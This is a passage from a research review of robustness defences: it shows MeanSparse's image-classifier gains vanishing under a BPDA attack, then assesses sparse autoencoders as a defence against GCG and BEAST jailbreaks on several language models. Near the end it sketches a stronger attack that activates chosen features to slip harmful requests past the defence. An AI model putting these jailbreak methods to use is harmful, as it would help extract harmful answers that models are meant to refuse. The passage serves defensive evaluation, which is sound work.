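Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse to some of the most robust networks available. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. The gain was 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, where the score reached 44.78%, and 2.6 points on ImageNet, where it reached 62.12%. Clean accuracy fell by about a tenth of a percentage point on each dataset.

These would be large gains for so little work. MeanSparse started from WideResNet-94-16, a very large CIFAR-10 network trained with 300 million synthetic images. A smaller network from the same project, WideResNet-82-8, reached 71.59%. MeanSparse therefore appeared to add about three-quarters as much robustness as moving from the smaller network to the larger one.

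The jump at the edge of the band was an obvious reason for doubt, since jumps had made the original tests of k-winners-take-all misleading. Amini and colleagues knew gradient masking was possible and ran black-box and adaptive attacks to check for it, but these did not expose the problem.

### The attack that erased them

The RobustBench leaderboard now lists a second, lower score for each MeanSparse network next to its AutoAttack score. The lower scores on CIFAR-10 come from AutoPGD combined with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues that computes gradients through a smooth substitute. RobustBench reports the same kind of attack for CIFAR-100. The model tables Croce and colleagues publish with the benchmark also give lower scores for the other MeanSparse networks, probably because of the same attack.

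| Dataset, budget and network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5, WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
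| ImageNet, 4/255, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | – | 58.22% |

None of the six networks shows the originally reported gains from MeanSparse, and all are slightly less robust with it than without it. Most of the drops are below 0.7 points and are weak evidence of harm, because the MeanSparse networks faced an extra attack, which can only lower a score. The RaWideResNet's drop of 2.1 points is harder to attribute to that attack.

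The gains disappeared because of the operator's shape. In the example, as an activation rises from just below 0.10 to just above 0.30, the output rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the same amount as it would without MeanSparse. With MeanSparse, however, the output rises in two jumps of 0.10, one at each edge of the band, and stays flat between them. The gradient is zero on the flat stretch and does not reflect either jump.

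Over many activations, the jumps make up for the changes that the operator erases. If an attack adds 0.02 to each of 110 activations spaced evenly between 0.08 and 0.30, ten enter the band from below and ten leave it at the top. Each of these 20 outputs rises by about 0.11, while the other 90 stay at 0.20. The total rises by 2.2, the same amount as without MeanSparse.

This calculation assumes that the activations are evenly spread and all move together, so it doesn't prove that the operator can never help. But it does show why BPDA is well suited to attacking the operator. The natural substitute for the operator is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1 everywhere, the same as the operator's average slope across the band. This substitution gives the attacker back the information that the flat stretch removed.

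### Why the earlier tests missed it

Most defences that mask gradients fail badly under the right attack. MeanSparse lost only two to three points, because at a moderate α most activations lie outside the band and their gradients are intact. Ordinary AutoPGD still found the great majority of the adversarial examples, missing only those that depended on pushing activations across the edge of a band.

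Masking on this scale is hard to detect with a black-box attack. RobustBench's warning about unreliable scores depends on Square Attack, which is usually weaker than gradient attacks against adversarially trained networks and can miss the same images. The MeanSparse entries have no such warning, but the k-winners-take-all entry does, because its masking was severe enough for Square Attack's random search to detect. AutoAttack gave that network 18.50% robust accuracy, and repeating Square Attack 30 times and running AutoPGD once more reduced it to 7.40%.

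MeanSparse also met the leaderboard's entry conditions, because it makes only some of the gradients zero. Croce and colleagues accept results from outside attacks, and they rank models by the lowest known robust accuracy instead of by the AutoAttack score.

*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack whose changes follow patterns of particular frequency, position and orientation on a group of robust networks that included a MeanSparse model. On ImageNet, examples made on one robust network fooled another 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.9% for AutoAttack. The attack's limit matches the usual per-pixel limit in volume but not in shape, so these rates are not comparable with leaderboard scores. They also average over several defences, so they don't isolate the effect of MeanSparse. They suggest that robustness under one kind of limit may not extend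 to attacks with another.

### Where sparse networks stand on RobustBench

As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard at 8/255 is a dense one, the plain WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71%. The 75.28% that Bunzel used for the best CIFAR-10 model is the AutoAttack score of its MeanSparse version, which now ranks second. The leaderboard has 99 entries, and five of them use a sparsity method:

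| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 7 | RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 68.94% |
| 48 | WideResNet-28-10 pruned with HYDRA | 88.98% | 57.14% |
| 85 | ResNet-18 pruned by dynamic network rewiring | 87.32% | 40.41% |
| 94 | DenseNet-121 with k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 7.40% |

The ranks are poor evidence of how well the methods themselves work. MeanSparse ranks high because it was applied to networks that were already excellent, while HYDRA dates from 2020, before synthetic training images became common. Still, no sparsity method on the list has made the best network of its time more robust under the strongest known attack.

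Compressed networks do much better on a separate RobustBench list, which ranks networks by accuracy under accidental corruption such as noise and fog. Networks from *A Winning Hand* (2021), a study of compression, take the top three places for CIFAR-10. The best has 92.78% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 89.60% for the best network from any other study. These results fit the earlier ones for top-k transformers and sparse training, where sparsity helped against random noise and corruption, but they don't measure robustness to deliberate attacks.

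On ImageNet, the MeanSparse version of Swin-L ranks third with 58.92%, behind its own base network and another network with 59.68%. These tables are incomplete, however. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack, over 11 points above the best entry in the table, for a network with a billion weights trained on a billion images. So far, larger models and more data have improved robustness far more than any change to a trained network.

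### How a sparse autoencoder changes a language model

Avoiding retraining matters more for language models, and researchers have already trained sparse autoencoders for many of them to study what the models represent. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* reused such autoencoders as a defence.

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of numbers, h. The autoencoder first converts this list into features and then rebuilds it:

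z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The rest of the model then uses the rebuilt list ĥ in place of h. The matrices W and offsets b come from earlier training, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the features. There are many more features than numbers in h, but only a few are active for any one token. The autoencoder for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 8B has about 65,000 features, while h has 4,096 numbers.

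This resembles the sparse coding that Sulam and colleagues used for images. The main difference is that sparse coding solves a new minimisation problem for every input, while an autoencoder computes its features in one step. The autoencoder also has no guarantee.

There are two reasons to expect some protection. First, ReLU removes any change that leaves a feature's input negative. If an attack raises the input from −0.3 to −0.1, the output is still zero. Second, the active features limit the directions in which ĥ can move. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2 9B had about 11 active features per token. As long as the same 11 stay active, a change in h can move ĥ in at most 11 independent directions, out of 3,584.

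However, this limit holds only while the attacker cannot activate other features. An attack on an image classifier has to keep every pixel close to its original value, but an attacker who adds text to a prompt can choose any words, and these can change h enough to activate entirely different features.

Running the autoencoder adds some computation. For LLaMA-3.1 8B, the autoencoder's two matrices hold about 0.54 billion weights, roughly 7% as many as the model itself.

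### Results under attack

The experiments covered jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers took about 218 harmful requests and used two automated methods, GCG and BEAST, to find text to add to each request that makes the model more likely to comply. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose the text, while BEAST searches through candidates without gradients. The attack success rate is the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

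When the attacks targeted each model directly, the autoencoder lowered GCG's reported median success rate across six models from 55.0% to 19.05%. BEAST's median was 19.35% without the autoencoder and 9.7% with it. These are the results for GCG on the individual models:

| Model | Plain request, original model | Plain request, with autoencoder | GCG on the original model | GCG aimed at the model with autoencoder | GCG text from the original model, reused on the model with autoencoder |
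|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 53.2% | 23.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6% | 1.8% | 77.3% | 38.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8% | 33.5% | 74.8% | 41.5% | 38.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 18.8% | 26.1% | 49.5% | 14.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 21.6% | 10.1% | 43.1% | 5.5% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 16.1% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% |

The direct attack is partly adaptive, because GCG computes its gradient through the autoencoder. It succeeded less often on all six models with an autoencoder than without one, which is better evidence of robustness than the results of the transferred attacks described earlier.

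### Signs that the attacks were too weak

Judging by several rows of the table, the direct attacks were probably weak. On LLaMA-3.1 8B with the autoencoder, the plain request worked 26.1% of the time and GCG only 14.2%. An attacker can always send the plain request, so an attack that does worse has failed. GCG also did worse than the plain request on LLaMA-3.3 70B with the autoencoder, and no better on Mistral.

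Even without the defence, BEAST succeeded less often than the plain request on four of the six original models. On Gemma-2 27B, the rates were 31.2% for BEAST and 52.8% for the plain request. The fall in BEAST's median success rate is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder protects a model.

On both LLaMA models, attack text made for the original model succeeded more often against the defended model than attack text made for the defended model itself (18.1% versus 5.5% on the 70B model). Stochastic activation pruning had shown the same warning sign before stronger attacks defeated it.

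A fairer estimate uses whichever of the plain request, the direct GCG attack or the reused text succeeds most often against each defended model. The median success rate is then 25.0%, compared with 53.2% for GCG on the original models. This is still a large reduction, but it is an upper limit on the protection, because a better attack could only raise the 25.0%.

The paper argues that gradient masking can't explain the results because gradients pass through the autoencoder unobstructed. But unobstructed gradients can still guide an attack poorly. On LLaMA-3.1 8B, the similarity between gradients at successive steps rose from 0.50 to 0.80 with the autoencoder, and the attack's loss was 31% higher. The paper describes this as stagnation, meaning that the search got stuck, which could happen because no successful attack text exists or because this search method can't find it.

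Running the attack for longer would help distinguish these explanations. In one comparison, GCG ran for 1,500 steps instead of 500 on 50 requests. Text made for the defended LLaMA-3.1 8B then worked on the original model 64% of the time, up from 24%, so 500 steps had been too few. Text made for the original models worked no better on the defended ones after the extra steps. The comparison left out the most important case, which is testing text from the longer attack on the defended model it was made for.

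### Sparsity, layers and normal behaviour

The experiments that varied the autoencoder used only transferred text. These are the results for different levels of sparsity on Gemma-2 9B:

| Average number of active features | Success of text made for the original model |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |
| No autoencoder | 77.3% |

The last two rows show that most of the reduction does not require extreme sparsity, since the success rate fell by 56 points even with 310 active features. Automated attacks often produce text tuned to one exact model, so any change to the activations might make the attack fail. A useful control would add random errors to the activations, of the same size as the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. If these gave the same protection, sparsity would not be the cause.

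The layer mattered at least as much. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, where the results varied even more:

| Model | No autoencoder | Success rate at selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 77.3% | layer 5: 0.9%; 10: 3.7%; 20: 13.9%; 30: 8.1%; 35: 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | layer 3: 31.6%; 7: 0.0%; 15: 16.2%; 23: 59.6%; 27: 53.7% |

The autoencoder gave Qwen no protection at layer 23. The choice of autoencoder can also make a large difference. At layer 19 of LLaMA-3.1 8B, the reused text worked 22.5% of the time with the autoencoder from the main experiment and 0.5% of the time with a different one.

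An autoencoder never rebuilds h perfectly, and the errors can change the model's behaviour even without an attack. With the autoencoder from the main experiment, LLaMA-3.1 8B answered 26.1% of the plain harmful requests, up from 18.8%, so the defence weakened its refusals. Refusals also weakened when the autoencoder was in a very early layer of Gemma or a late layer of LLaMA. The researchers recommend the middle layers as a compromise.

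They did not measure general ability, such as accuracy on questions or code. This also affects how to interpret the attack results, because a model that has become worse at everything may give fewer useful answers to harmful requests. The settings with the fewest active features look best in the first table but are also the most likely to damage the model.

Protection against ready-made jailbreaks was smaller and depended on how the answers were judged. For 1,500 prompts from existing collections, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic judge, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to a second. A simpler test based on refusal phrases showed no meaningful change, with rates of 96.0% and 96.9%.

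### Attacks on the features themselves

A defence that depends on an autoencoder's features is only as reliable as those features, and Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), cited in the robustness paper, found that small changes to an input can be used to manipulate them. An attacker might therefore be able to activate chosen features and get a harmful request through the bottleneck. GCG does not target features directly, because it only searches for text that makes the model's answer begin in a certain way. A better adapted attack could first find which features are active when the model complies with a request, then search for text that activates them.

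The paper offers some evidence that successful attacks rely on a common set of features, which could in principle help a defender detect them, but attack texts share only slightly more features with each other than random texts do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most active features overlapped by an average of 0.36 between two attack texts, 0.33 between two random texts, and 0.09 between an attack text and a random text. The overlap among attacks therefore gives little reason to think that blocking a fixed set of features would stop an attacker who can choose others.
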